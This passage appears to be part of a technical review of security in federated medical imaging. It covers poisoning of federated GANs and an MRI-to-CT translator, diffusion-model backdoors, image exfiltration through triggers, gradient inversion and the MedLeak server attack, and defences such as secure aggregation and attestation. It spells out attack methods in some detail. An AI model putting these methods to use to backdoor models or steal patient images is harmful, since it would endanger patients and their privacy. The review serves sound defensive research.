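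### Where the reported loss can mislead

FedDetect relies on hospital D to report a loss that incriminates it. Jin and Li assume that trusted hardware ensures D reports the true value. Without that hardware, D could patch all its images and report a loss of 0.8, and the server could not check the figure because the discriminator stays at the hospital. A false report can also harm an honest hospital. If the three honest hospitals have losses of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, the numbers are the same as in the second case above, but an honest hospital now has the highest score.

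*Generating Synthetic Data in a Secure Federated General Adversarial Networks* (2022), a paper on sharing data between health registries, discusses, as a general design question, whether the server and the other participants can trust each participant's training steps. Proof that hospital D ran every step correctly would make its loss report reliable, but it would not show that the images were clean, so the server would still need a test such as FedDetect.

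The server can also flag an honest hospital because its patients are unusual. Suppose hospital D is a children's hospital and the shared generator mostly draws adult chests. D's discriminator can easily reject those images, so D reports a high loss and the server reduces its weight. The generator then learns even less about children, which keeps D's loss high and leads to more flags. Within about ten rounds, the federation could lose the only hospital that would have taught the generator to draw children's X-rays. This could not happen in Jin and Li's experiment because they split the images randomly. A hospital federation would do better to respond to a flag by inspecting some of the flagged hospital's images, since a patch on every one of them is easy to see.

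Several attackers can make one another harder to detect. Among six hospitals, with honest losses spaced evenly from 0.7 upwards, a lone attacker with a loss of 6.9 scores 0.78. If a second attacker reports 6.8, both score about 0.61, because one cut separates the pair from the honest hospitals and a second is needed to separate them from each other. In a federation of four, two attackers would escape detection entirely, because marking both would break the rule that fewer than half the participants can be marked. Jin and Li exclude this case by assumption.

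An attacker could also patch only some of its images. With a perfect discriminator and realistic generated images, hospital D would have a loss of about 1.1 if it patched half of its X-rays. This is again the second case in the table, where the outcome depended on the cutoff. Patching fewer images would also weaken the attack, and nobody seems to have measured whether an attacker can patch enough of them to do real damage while keeping its loss inconspicuous.

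Mislabelled images are harder for FedDetect to find. The label-flipping attack studied by Shah and Ghosh gives the discriminator no shortcut, so the generator's loss has no obvious reason to become extreme. They tested no defence, but argue that a useful detector would have to examine the generated images for each label separately. They doubt that this is practical when the defender does not know which class the attacker has chosen, because $C$ classes give $C(C-1)$ possible source and target pairs. The 62 classes of FEMNIST give 3,782 pairs. A generator that produces only normal and pneumonia X-rays has two, so the objection is much weaker there.

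### Other defences for federated GANs

Research on GANs that receive bad feedback predates these attacks. *Robust GANs against Dishonest Adversaries* (2018) analysed discriminators whose output an adversary alters, for example by reporting $1-D(x)$ in place of $D(x)$. The paper defined a GAN as robust if it still learns the right images when the adversary is honest most of the time, and found that the standard GAN is not robust in this sense. Hospital D's discriminator reports its output unaltered but has learned to judge images wrongly, so correcting for altered outputs would not necessarily help.

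*Attacks and Defenses for Free-Riders in Multi-Discriminator GAN* (2022) concerns a design with one generator at the server and a discriminator at each participant. A free-rider wants the finished generator without contributing to its training. The proposed defence lets the server evict participants whose discriminators do not behave like those of honest ones. It improved image quality by up to 71 percent compared with no defence, even when 67 percent of the participants were free-riders, far more than the minority that FedDetect can handle. The results do not show whether the same check would catch hospital D, because a free-rider has done no real training, while hospital D has trained properly on patched images.

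Few other options existed by 2024. *A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models* (2024) lists FedDetect and a scheme meant to reduce model poisoning by combining federated GANs with a blockchain shared by the participants and a method for splitting secrets among them. Most of the other integrity work it covers uses generative models to protect federated learning in general, for instance by training a network to recognise malicious updates. In one such method, the server uses a GAN to reconstruct training data from each participant's update and excludes participants whose data fall below an accuracy threshold. In hospitals, this would reconstruct the patient images that federated learning is supposed to keep private.

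Newer work has not filled the gap. Shah and Ghosh describe robust aggregation and scoring each participant's contribution as promising, but test neither on conditional GANs. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* uses the median to defend against a site that adds noise to its training images. No one seems to have independently replicated FedDetect as of late 2026. Jin and Li planned to test it with more hospitals and on diffusion models. Diffusion models have no discriminator to overfit a patch, so FedDetect would need a different source for the signal it depends on.

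## Federated image translation and diffusion models

Each hospital trains one network and uploads all of it for a diffusion model and for many image translators, as it would for a classifier. Training on poisoned images therefore changes the uploaded network directly.

### Noise in the training scans of an MRI-to-CT model

The first security study of a federated medical image translator appears to be *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, by Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026). Their network turns a brain MRI into a synthetic CT for radiotherapy planning. The data came from 102 patients at five centres: A, B, C and D (15, 14, 21 and 29 patients) for training, and E (23 patients) only for external testing. The centres' datasets differed in scanner, magnetic field strength and resolution, whereas Jin and Li's experiments divided images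 randomly.

All four training centres took part in each of 20 rounds. The server used FedAvg, and each centre trained with FedProx's penalty for straying from the shared model. In each attack, one centre replaced its MRI and CT scans with noisier versions:

$$x_{\text{poisoned}} = (1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\,n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_x, \sigma_x^2)$$

Here $x$ is the original scan, $n$ is random noise with the same mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$ as that scan, and $\gamma$ is the share of noise, which was 10, 50 or 100 percent. At 100 percent, the images show none of the patient's anatomy, and the noise in the MRI is unrelated to the noise in the CT, so the network can learn little more from that centre than the average brightness of a CT.

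The main measure was the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between the synthetic CT and the real one. It is measured in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale of how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, where water is 0 and air is −1,000. The table gives the error at the other centres when centre D was the attacker.

| Noise at centre D | Rule | Centre A | Centre B | Centre C | Centre E (external) |
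|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | FedAvg | 87 | 119 | 95 | 107 |
| None | Median | 89 | 109 | 98 | 109 |
| 10% | FedAvg | 95 | 135 | 99 | 121 |
| 10% | Median | 87 | 113 | 95 | 109 |
| 50% | FedAvg | 186 | 229 | 182 | 207 |
| 50% | Median | 83 | 110 | 96 | 114 |
| 100% | FedAvg | 765 | 790 | 740 | 787 |
| 100% | Median | 85 | 123 | 127 | 131 |

Full noise at centre D made the FedAvg model useless, with errors above 740 HU at every other centre. The median rule, which takes the middle value of each parameter, reduced the error to 85–127 HU at the other training centres and 131 HU at centre E. Centre C's error remained about 30 HU above its usual level. Some of this excess may come from losing centre D's 29 patients rather than from the noise, but the study reports no run without centre D to separate the two effects.

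Under FedAvg, errors rose much faster than the size of the attacking centre. Full noise at centre A, which had 15 patients, produced errors of 192 to 215 HU at the other centres, compared with 504 to 842 HU when the noise was at centre C, which had 21 patients.

At 10 percent noise, the median had no consistent advantage. It gave the lower error in all eight comparisons where centre C or D was the attacker, but in only three of the eight where centre A or B was. Raggio and colleagues suggest that light noise may look like an ordinary difference between scanners. The two rules also perform differently without an attack. Relative to each rule's own attack-free baseline, light noise at centre C or D raised the error by 4 to 16 HU under FedAvg and by less than 5 HU under the median. With only about 16 test patients across the four training centres, differences of a few HU may be due to chance.

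The attack is untargeted poisoning, not a backdoor, because it damages every patient's synthetic CT without a trigger.

### From a brightness error to a dose error

Radiotherapy software uses HU values to estimate how much tissue weakens the beam. For soft tissue, 10 HU corresponds to a density difference of roughly 1 percent. Suppose a synthetic CT shows brain tissue 20 HU too low along a 10 cm path. The software would treat the path as 2 percent less dense, as if it were 9.8 cm long. In proton therapy, where the beam's energy determines how deep it travels, the protons would stop about 2 mm short of the planned point. With an ordinary X-ray beam, the dose at that depth would be wrong by roughly 1 percent.

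Random errors partly cancel along the beam's path, whereas a bias in one direction accumulates. The mean absolute error may not reflect this difference. If half the points in a scan are 100 HU too high and the other half are 100 HU too low, the mean absolute error is 100 HU and the average error is zero. Lowering every point by 20 HU changes the errors to +80 and −120 HU, which leaves the mean absolute error at 100 HU but gives the scan a bias of −20 HU.

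The noise formula could produce a bias like this, because the noise has the same average brightness as the scan, not an average of zero. Suppose the scan averages −600 HU because much of it is air. With 10 percent noise, brain tissue at 40 HU becomes, on average,

$$0.9 \times 40 + 0.1 \times (-600) = -24 \text{ HU}$$

which is 64 HU too low. If this error passed through FedAvg in proportion to centre D's 37 percent of the training centres' patients, the shared model would show brain tissue about 23 HU too low. Real networks do not average so neatly, and Raggio and colleagues reported neither the direction of the errors nor any dose calculations. They warn that routine checks could miss small, systematic distortions, because those checks mostly assess whether the anatomy looks plausible.

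### What the updates reveal about patients

Raggio and colleagues also tested two attacks by a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn about patients. In the first, called deep leakage from gradients, the server starts with a blank image and adjusts it until its gradient matches that of the hospital's real MRI slice. Even with one slice per training batch, which favours the attacker, the attack recovered only a rough outline of the head. The structural similarity to the original was about 0.16, on a scale where identical images score 1. The network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale its internal values, probably helped prevent a better reconstruction.

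The second attack, membership inference, tests whether a centre used a particular patient's scans for training. The server calculates how the scans would change the model and compares that change with each centre's update. An unusually close match with one centre suggests that it trained on the scans. The area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination, was between 0.92 and 0.99 at the four centres. The attacker already needed the patient's MRI and CT, so the attack reveals where someone was a patient rather than what the scans look like.

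Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that this attack requires. When it was used, the attack's AUC fell to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54 at centres A to D, and the quality of the synthetic CTs hardly changed. Raggio and colleagues describe these AUCs as close to random, but 0.23 is less reassuring because an attacker who reversed every answer would reach 0.77. That result may be due to chance, since centre A had only 15 patients.

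Secure aggregation does not protect against poisoning, and it conflicts with the median rule. Raggio and colleagues tested the two defences separately, so their results do not show how a federation protected against both kinds of attack would perform.

### How a trigger controls a generator

When attacking a classifier, an attacker puts the trigger in the patient's image. A generator that starts from random numbers receives no patient image, so the attacker puts the trigger in those numbers. Salem and colleagues did this with GANs in 2020, and *The Devil is in the GAN* (2021) showed that an attacker could add such a backdoor to a generative model that someone else had already trained.

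*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) then presented the first backdoor in a diffusion model. In its example, a generator of celebrity faces worked as usual from ordinary noise but produced a particular picture of a cat when the noise contained a pattern shaped like eyeglasses. According to *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), later attacks added other targets, such as a whole category of images, and put triggers in the text prompt.

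Ordinary diffusion training mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + b_t\,\epsilon$$

As the step $t$ increases, $a_t$ shrinks towards zero and the image disappears into the noise. For the backdoor, the attacker also trains on mixtures that contain a trigger $\delta$ and a chosen target image $\hat{x}_0$:

$$\hat{x}_t = a_t\,\hat{x}_0 + b_t\,\epsilon + c_t\,\delta$$

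The coefficient $c_t$ sets the trigger's strength at each step. Suppose $\delta$ is a white square in the corner of the static and $\hat{x}_0$ is an X-ray that hospital D has chosen. This training teaches the network to move towards that X-ray whenever the square is present. At the noisiest steps, hardly anything else in the mixture indicates which image to recover, which is why *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* (2026) describes the trigger as a learned cue. Static without the square still leads to ordinary X-rays, because the network also trains on normal mixtures.

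The training program generates the noise, so someone who can only alter files in hospital D's image archive cannot plant this trigger. The attacker has to change the local training, which makes the attack a form of model poisoning. Using the backdoor also requires control over the starting noise, which the software normally draws at random. An attacker with that much access could often replace the generator's output with another image. A trigger in the noise is therefore a poor way to deceive a doctor, though it can be useful for extracting stored information from a model.

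### Stronger triggers and weaker defences

*TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) attacks diffusion models with less poisoned data than earlier methods needed, because it searches for a better trigger before planting the backdoor. It looks for a faint pattern that already pushes the clean model's output towards the target image, so training has less to change. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 85 percent of the time with 0.5 percent of the training data poisoned, compared with the 10 percent that earlier attacks typically required. With 5 percent poisoned, its success rate reached nearly 100 percent after three to five epochs.

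Some of this success might occur even in a clean model, as with optimised triggers for classifiers. Truong and Le assume that the attacker trains and publishes the entire model. In a federation, averaging would dilute the backdoor, and they did not test how much would remain.

Defences developed for the first diffusion backdoors can also fail against later ones. *BadRSSD*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, attacks a type of diffusion model that learns a compressed description of each image. The attack trains the model to move the description of an image with a small corner patch towards that of the attacker's target. The table compares the attack's success rate before and after each defence with that of BadDiffusion, the attack from 2022.

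| Defence | BadDiffusion before | BadDiffusion after | BadRSSD before | BadRSSD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisDet, which looks for unusual noise | 71% | 8% | 95% | 93% |
| Elijah, which reconstructs the trigger and removes related parts of the network | 71% | 4% | 95% | 94% |
| TERD, which reconstructs the trigger | 71% | 8% | 95% | 92% |

Wang and colleagues explain that the defences look for traces in the noise or the pixels, while their backdoor acts mainly through the compressed description. A federation that tested its finished generator only with these defences could miss a newer backdoor. The experiments used everyday photographs and faces, and the attacker again controlled the whole model.

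### Triggers in the input of an image translator

An image translator gives the attacker an easier place for a trigger, because the user supplies an image every time. *GoodDiffusion* (2026) defines this kind of backdoor for diffusion models that turn one image into another. The attacker adds a pattern $k$ to an input image and pairs the result with a chosen output. The model then trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned pairs:

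$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \pi\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{poisoned}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training error on each kind of pair and $\pi$ is the poisoned share. Hospital D could add a faint pattern to some of its MRI scans and pair them with altered CTs, such as CTs with lowered HU values. After training, the model would produce an inaccurate synthetic CT from an MRI with the pattern, while synthetic CTs from other patients' MRIs would look normal.

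This attack may need only access to the image archive. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) attacks a generator guided by an outline of the desired picture, changing only the training data and keeping the standard training objective. The trigger can also be hard to see. *Parasite* (2025) hides it inside the input image with steganography (concealing information in an ordinary-looking file) and reports that the model could recognise it to some extent.

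Researchers have also built backdoors into other image-to-image networks, as in *I2I Backdoor* (2024), but there seems to be no published test on a medical image translator. Raggio and colleagues' network would be a natural one to test. Their preprocessing corrects uneven brightness in each MRI and resizes every scan, which might erase a faint trigger pattern or at least make it differ between hospitals. Nobody has measured whether a backdoor would survive both that preprocessing and the averaging of four centres' models.

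### Getting private images out through a shared diffusion model

An attacker can use triggers in the noise to steal private images. *DataStealing* (Gan, Miao and Yang, NeurIPS 2024) describes an attacker who works at one participant, where security rules forbid copying images to a USB stick or sending them over the network but allow the trained model to leave. The attacker trains the local model to associate each of many triggers with a different private image. After the project releases the shared model, someone outside enters the triggers one at a time and collects the images.

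Each trigger is a set of small marks at different positions in the noise. Choosing two positions out of 225 gives 25,200 triggers, and choosing three gives almost 1.9 million, so the attack is limited by how many images the network can store rather than by the number of triggers. It exposes only the images of patients at hospitals where the attacker controls the training.

Gan and colleagues simulated five participants, one of them malicious, starting from a pre-trained diffusion model. They tried to steal 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 (32 pixels wide), 500 celebrity faces (64 pixels) and 50 pictures of bedrooms (256 pixels). Mixing the triggered images into the attacker's training data barely worked. Magnifying the attacker's update fivefold, as in model replacement, worked well under plain FedAvg but failed against most defences. Their method changes only the most important parameters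 and adjusts the magnification according to whether the server seems to have accepted the previous update.

The table gives this method's mean squared error between recovered and original images when participants had different mixes of data. Lower values mean closer copies, and Gan and colleagues consider the backdoor almost ineffective when the error is above 0.1.

| Server's rule | 1,000 photographs | 500 faces | 50 bedrooms |
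|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.259 |
| FedAvg | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.054 |
| FoolsGold | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| Multi-metrics | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Krum | 0.086 | 0.037 | 0.163 |
| Geometric median | 0.123 | 0.103 | 0.116 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.127 | 0.131 | 0.113 |

FoolsGold offered almost no protection. It looks for attackers whose updates resemble one another, and there was only one attacker. Multi-metrics, which combines several measures of distance between updates, did little better. Multi-Krum and the geometric median resisted the attack throughout these tests. But in a longer run on CIFAR-10, the attack also defeated Multi-Krum after 1,500 rounds, with an error of 0.009.

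The theft also lowered the quality of ordinary generated images. Under FedAvg, FID rose from 6.2 to 12.9 on the photographs and from 9.8 to 22.3 on the bedrooms, but only from 6.0 to 7.0 on the faces. A federation that tracked FID might notice the first two increases. After the attacker left, about 100 rounds of honest training made the backdoor almost ineffective, but this helps only if training continues that long before anyone copies the model.

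Gan and colleagues suggest releasing generated images instead of the model, so that outsiders cannot enter the triggers. This protects a hospital federation less well, because every participant receives the shared model in every round, and an accomplice at another hospital could use the triggers to extract the images.

They did not test medical images, mentioning them only as an example of private data, and no one else seems to have demonstrated the attack on them. The results on bedroom images suggest that large scans may be harder to steal, since the copies were less exact even though the attacker stored only 50 images. But those tests also ran for half as many rounds as the CIFAR-10 tests and used fewer training images per round.

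### Related thefts of medical images

*Data Stealing Attack on Medical Images* (2022) describes a related attack outside the federated diffusion setting, in which an exported network carries training images out of a protected data store. The paper names federated learning as another possible setting for the attack.

In *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement*, Thellier, Li and colleagues (2026) hid up to 99 brain MRI volumes in a 30 MB model. They compressed each image slice into 512 numbers, placed those numbers among the network's starting parameters and trained the network normally. An attacker could later read the numbers back and reconstruct approximate images with a separate decoder. When about a tenth of the parameters were used this way, the model's score for outlining tumours fell from 77.0 to 73.9. The attack does not transfer directly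 to FedAvg, because the server chooses the starting parameters and other hospitals' updates alter them in every round.

*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which each trigger, placed in the input image, makes the model return a piece of a stored training image. The attack made a brain MRI segmentation model memorise its entire dataset and reduced its segmentation performance by 4.2 percent. To retrieve the images, an attacker only needs to send the model inputs and see its outputs, so keeping the parameters secret would not stop the attack. Luzon and colleagues list tampered training code in federated learning as one way to plant the backdoor.

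Operators of a protected data store can avoid much of this risk by refusing to export generators. *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (2025) argues that operators are unlikely to export generators anyway, because they could obviously leak images. A federation that trains a generator cannot refuse to share it, since sharing it is the purpose of the project.

Diffusion models can accidentally memorise some of the medical images they are trained on, so finding a patient's scan among generated images does not prove that someone attacked the model. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) reports that repeated training images, very specific captions and long training make memorisation more likely. A particular trigger reliably retrieves a stolen image, unlike one memorised by accident, but an investigator would have to know the trigger to check.

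### From a poisoned generator to a diagnostic model

An attacker can also target a diagnostic model through generated images, without controlling the noise. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 after adding a trigger to images of one class, leaving all labels correct. The generator learned to include the trigger in images of that class, and a classifier trained on equal numbers of real and generated images learned to associate the trigger with the class.

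The table compares the attack success rate with that of conventional attacks, which poison the classifier's real training images directly. In both cases the attacker poisoned either all or half of the target class.

| Trigger | Direct, all | Through generator, all | Direct, half | Through generator, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
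| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |

The generator best preserved the trigger from SIG, which adds regular stripes across the image. Narcissus and COMBAT depend on finer detail, which the generator reproduced less faithfully. Ordinary tests would have shown little sign of the attack. With the stripes, FID rose from 9.0 to 9.5, and the classifier's clean accuracy was 94.2 percent, compared with 94.5 percent with a clean generator.

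In a federation, the generator would probably reproduce the trigger less often. Suppose hospital D, one of four equal hospitals, puts the white square on all its normal X-rays, and the shared generator reflects the four hospitals' data accurately. About a quarter of the generated "normal" X-rays would then show the square. Lu and colleagues did not test a share below one half, and halving the share had already weakened every trigger. But if a hospital generated 1,000 images for each diagnosis, about 250 normal X-rays and no pneumonia X-rays would have the square, so every X-ray with the square would still be a normal one. Hospital D could try to raise the share by magnifying its update.

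Starting from a public model may offer some protection. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on images with the COMBAT trigger, the resulting classifier's attack success rate was only 2.5 percent. Stable Diffusion works on compressed images, and the compression blurs small details. After they strengthened the trigger and changed the training objective, the rate rose to 46.5 percent, and the stripes reached 63.7 percent with the same kind of fine-tuning. An attacker who could only edit the image archive could strengthen the trigger but not change the objective.

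Poisoned synthetic images can then spread a backdoor to a second federation. Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, simulated a server that trains the initial model on synthetic images and reuses them in every round to combine what the participants have learned. A fifth of the images outside the target class carried a trigger and a false label. Every participant was honest. With ten participants and CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 92 to 94 percent, compared with 29 to 41 percent for a conventional attack by a participant that magnified its updates.

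The participants trained on clean data, so defences that look for unusual updates had little to detect. With Krum, the attack's success rate was still 84 to 93 percent. The backdoor depended on the server using the poisoned images repeatedly. When Li and colleagues used them only to train the initial model, the success rate gradually fell to about 10 percent as the participants trained on their own data. If a hospital federation used synthetic X-rays only to train the initial model, the backdoor might also fade over time.

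The idea that one hospital could backdoor another hospital's diagnostic model through a shared generator is an inference from separate results. The only part of this route that appears to have been demonstrated on medical images is Jin and Li's finding that ruined images from a federated GAN can lower a diagnostic model's accuracy, which is not a backdoor. Gan and colleagues showed that one participant can plant triggers in a federated diffusion model, but those triggers were in the noise, not in the generated images. The evidence that generated images can backdoor a classifier comes from photographs and a generator that the attacker trained alone.

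A hospital could catch the simplest version of the attack by looking through the generated X-rays before using them. A white square in a quarter of the normal images would be hard to miss, although faint stripes would be much harder to see.

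## Protections outside the averaging rule

Most of the defences so far require the server to examine what each hospital sends. Hospitals have good reason to refuse, because an update can reveal the patient images used to compute it. If they hide their updates, they have to look for attacks in the training software, the finished model, or the way each hospital handles its images.

### Secure aggregation with three hospitals

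Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the updates without revealing any individual update. Suppose hospitals A, B and D have updates of 2, 6 and 40 for one parameter, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 90 + 23 gives 13.

1. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server cannot read. A and B share 57, A and D share 31, and B and D share 74.
2. One hospital in each pair adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.
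3. The hospitals upload the results and the server adds them up. Every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Value uploaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +57 +31 | 90 |
| B | 6 | −57 +74 | 23 |
| D | 40 | −31 −74 | 35 |
| Sum | 48 | 0 | 148, which wraps to 48 |

Taken alone, each uploaded value could conceal any number from 0 to 99. Real protocols use a much larger range, reserve half of it for negative numbers, and repeat the procedure for every parameter. To keep FedAvg's weighting, each hospital can multiply its update by its number of images before masking it.

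If hospital B loses its connection after step 1, its masks stay in the other two uploads and the sum is meaningless. The hospitals therefore split their secrets into pieces beforehand and exchange the pieces, so that enough hospitals together can reconstruct a missing hospital's masks. A dishonest server could pretend that B had dropped out and use the reconstructed masks to unmask the value B had sent. To prevent that, each hospital adds a second, private mask. The others will help reconstruct either kind of mask for a given hospital, but never both.

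The protection is weak in very small federations. If only two hospitals take part, as in Utrecht and Heidelberg, each can subtract its own update from the result and recover the other's. With three, any two can work together to recover the third's update.

### What the server can no longer check

Hospital D's update of 40 stood out before masking. The server now receives 90, 23 and 35, and D's value no longer stands out. The median, Krum, FLAME and FLTrust all need the separate updates, so the server cannot run them. *BaFFLe* (2020), a paper on detecting backdoors, calls this a severe security limitation because participants are no longer accountable for what they contribute. *Meta Federated Learning* (2021) argues that the server should not inspect updates even where it can, because inspection threatens participants' privacy.

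A few defences would still partly work when updates are masked. The robust learning rate needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of their signs, so the hospitals could submit masked signs in a second sum. But hospital D could then enter +50 where the rule allows only +1 or −1. For FedDetect, the hospitals could report their losses openly, but the server could not reduce the weight of one generator inside a masked sum. It could only exclude the suspected hospital from later rounds.

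### How much an update reveals

Raggio and colleagues tried to reconstruct an MRI slice from its gradient, a technique called gradient inversion. They recovered only a blurred image, which is a common result because quite different images can produce similar gradients.

Wang, Gan and colleagues, in *GradInvDiff*, narrowed the search with a diffusion model trained on public medical images. At each denoising step, the attack blends two candidates for the next, less noisy image:

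$$\mu = \gamma_t\,\mu_t^{*} + (1-\gamma_t)\,\mu_\theta(x_t, t)$$

The diffusion model outputs $\mu_\theta$, and $\mu_t^{*}$ is that output after a few adjustments that bring its gradient closer to the hospital's. The coefficient $\gamma_t$ falls from 1 to 0, so the gradient determines the outlines and the diffusion model adds the details.

The table compares this attack with two earlier ones, GGDM and IG, when the hospital trains ResNet18, a common diagnostic network. GGDM also uses a diffusion model, while IG does not. Closer copies have higher structural similarity (SSIM) and lower LPIPS.

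| Attack | Chest X-rays, SSIM | Chest X-rays, LPIPS | Liver CT, SSIM | Liver CT, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.264 | 0.797 | 0.382 | 0.655 |
| GGDM | 0.487 | 0.589 | 0.426 | 0.599 |
| GradInvDiff | 0.471 | 0.249 | 0.711 | 0.298 |

The liver images improved on both measures. On chest X-rays, the new attack's images looked much more like the originals than GGDM's did by LPIPS, but were no closer in structure. A diffusion model can add sharp, plausible detail that the gradient doesn't determine, so some of the detail in these X-rays may be invented. Wang and colleagues judged from the pictures that the attack recovers diagnostically critical details, but did not test whether a doctor or a classifier would reach the same diagnosis as from the originals.

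Their server also had an easier task than a real one would, because it received the gradient of a single batch, whereas a hospital normally uploads the combined effect of many batches. On images of blood cells, SSIM with ResNet18 fell from 0.578 for one image per batch to 0.390 for eight. Adding a little noise to the gradient lowered SSIM only to 0.523.

Secure aggregation blocks these attacks because they need one hospital's gradient. It does not block a server that tampers with the model. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MedLeak*, had the server insert two extra layers in front of the network. For one image $x$ and one unit of a linear layer, with output $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, the gradients are

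$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = g_i\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_i} = g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the error with respect to that output. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives the image exactly, without any guessing. The attacker uses similar public images to set up the layers so that they also work on large batches.

To get around the masking, the server sends these layers only to the target hospital. The other hospitals receive a version that makes their updates zero, so the sum equals the target's update. Within seconds, the attack recovered hundreds of images from one round of training, and the copies looked almost identical to the originals.

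The attack works only if the server is dishonest and the hospitals train whatever model they receive. Hospitals could compare a short digital fingerprint of the model before each round, which would expose a server that sends them different versions. They should also check that the architecture is the one they agreed on.

### Compromises between privacy and inspection

*SAFELearning* (2021) divides participants into random subgroups and reveals partial information about the model, so that the server can look for outliers without seeing any individual update. It also reduces each participant's computation from the order of $N^2 + mN$ to $N + n^2 + m$, where $N$ is the number of participants, $n$ the size of a subgroup and $m$ the number of parameters. This is a large reduction for the 1,000 users simulated in the experiments.

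A hospital federation would gain much less. Eight hospitals in groups of two give the server four sums to compare, and if it rejects a suspicious pair, it also discards an honest hospital's update. With four hospitals, the server has only two sums and cannot tell which sum is wrong. Groups this small also provide little privacy, since the sum of two updates still reveals a good deal about each.

Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about hidden numbers without revealing them. Hospital D would have to prove that its masked update satisfies

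$$\sum_j \Delta_{D,j}^2 \leq S^2$$

where $S$ is the longest update that the federation allows. The server rejects any upload without a valid proof. With millions of parameters, producing and checking these proofs takes far more computing than masking alone. They also enforce nothing more than clipping does, which protects a federation of four hospitals poorly.

Secure hardware allows a fuller inspection. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the computer's owner cannot read. The hospitals encrypt their updates so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The program inside applies Krum or the median and releases only the combined model. Before sending anything, each hospital gets a signed fingerprint of the program from the processor and checks that it matches the agreed code, a step called remote attestation.

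This resolves the conflict in principle, because no one can watch the inspection. However, it slows computation and requires specialised machines and trust in the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors by measuring timing or power use, or by tampering with the hardware.

### Attested training at the hospitals

Hospitals can use the same technology for their own training. If hospital D's machine proves that it ran the agreed program without changes, D cannot magnify its update, add a penalty that disguises it, or report a false loss to FedDetect. The program can also clip the update before masking it, which limits the update's size without the server having to see it.

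Attestation would also block the noise triggers in diffusion models, and therefore the theft of private images that Gan and colleagues describe, as long as the hardware is not compromised. But hospital D owns the machine and can open it, so the hospital is a more dangerous attacker than a remote intruder.

Attestation verifies the training program but not the training images, so it doesn't detect a white square added to those images. The program would still produce a valid certificate for the backdoored update. Jin and Li assumed trusted hardware throughout, and their patches still ruined the shared generator. Attestation therefore limits an attacker capable of model poisoning to data poisoning, which may still be enough to plant a backdoor in a small federation.

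Digital signatures could extend the protection to the images. If the scanner signs each image as it is taken, the training program can reject files that someone edited later. This would catch a pasted square but not a false label or a piece of metal taped to the patient.

### Checks on the finished model

A consortium can test the shared model without seeing any updates, so these checks work alongside secure aggregation. Trigger reconstruction searches for a small pattern that changes the model's answer. For each diagnosis $t$, the tester takes clean images $x$ and solves

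$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\ell$ its error, $p$ a pattern, and $m$ a mask that sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the last term penalises large masks. In a model without a backdoor, changing the prediction from "pneumonia" to "normal" should require altering much of the lung area. If changing a few pixels in one corner is enough, the model may have a backdoor.

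Neural Cleanse, a well-known 2019 version, compares the mask sizes across all classes and flags any that is unusually small. With only two diagnoses, both sizes are equally far from their median, so the comparison cannot identify either as unusual. In that case, a hospital would need a clean model of the same design for comparison. The search can also miss faint stripes across the whole image, because they do not fit in a small mask.

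Pruning relies on the idea that some neurons respond only to the trigger. The tester runs clean images through the model, finds the neurons that hardly react, and deletes them one by one until accuracy starts to fall. Neurons that respond to a rare disease may also be idle on most images. Similarly, if the test set contains no children, the tester could delete what the model learned from a children's hospital. An attacker who controls the local training can also make the backdoor use the same neurons as ordinary diagnosis.

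Fine-tuning continues training the model on clean images to try to remove the backdoor. This may not be enough, since honest training after the attack only slightly weakened the grid trigger on brain scans. A higher learning rate may remove more of the backdoor but could reduce accuracy. Testers need the trigger, or a good reconstruction of it, to tell whether fine-tuning has worked.

The simplest check is to test the model at a hospital that took no part in training. This can expose general damage, a collapsed model, or poor results for some group of patients, and the attacker has no influence over the test images. Like the members' own tests, it will miss the white square trigger, and it can also miss a natural one. If a natural trigger occurs in one patient in 10,000, a test on 1,000 patients has about a 90 percent chance of including no one with it. The outside hospital can add patches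 and stripes to its own images and measure the attack success rate, but this covers only the triggers its staff think to try.

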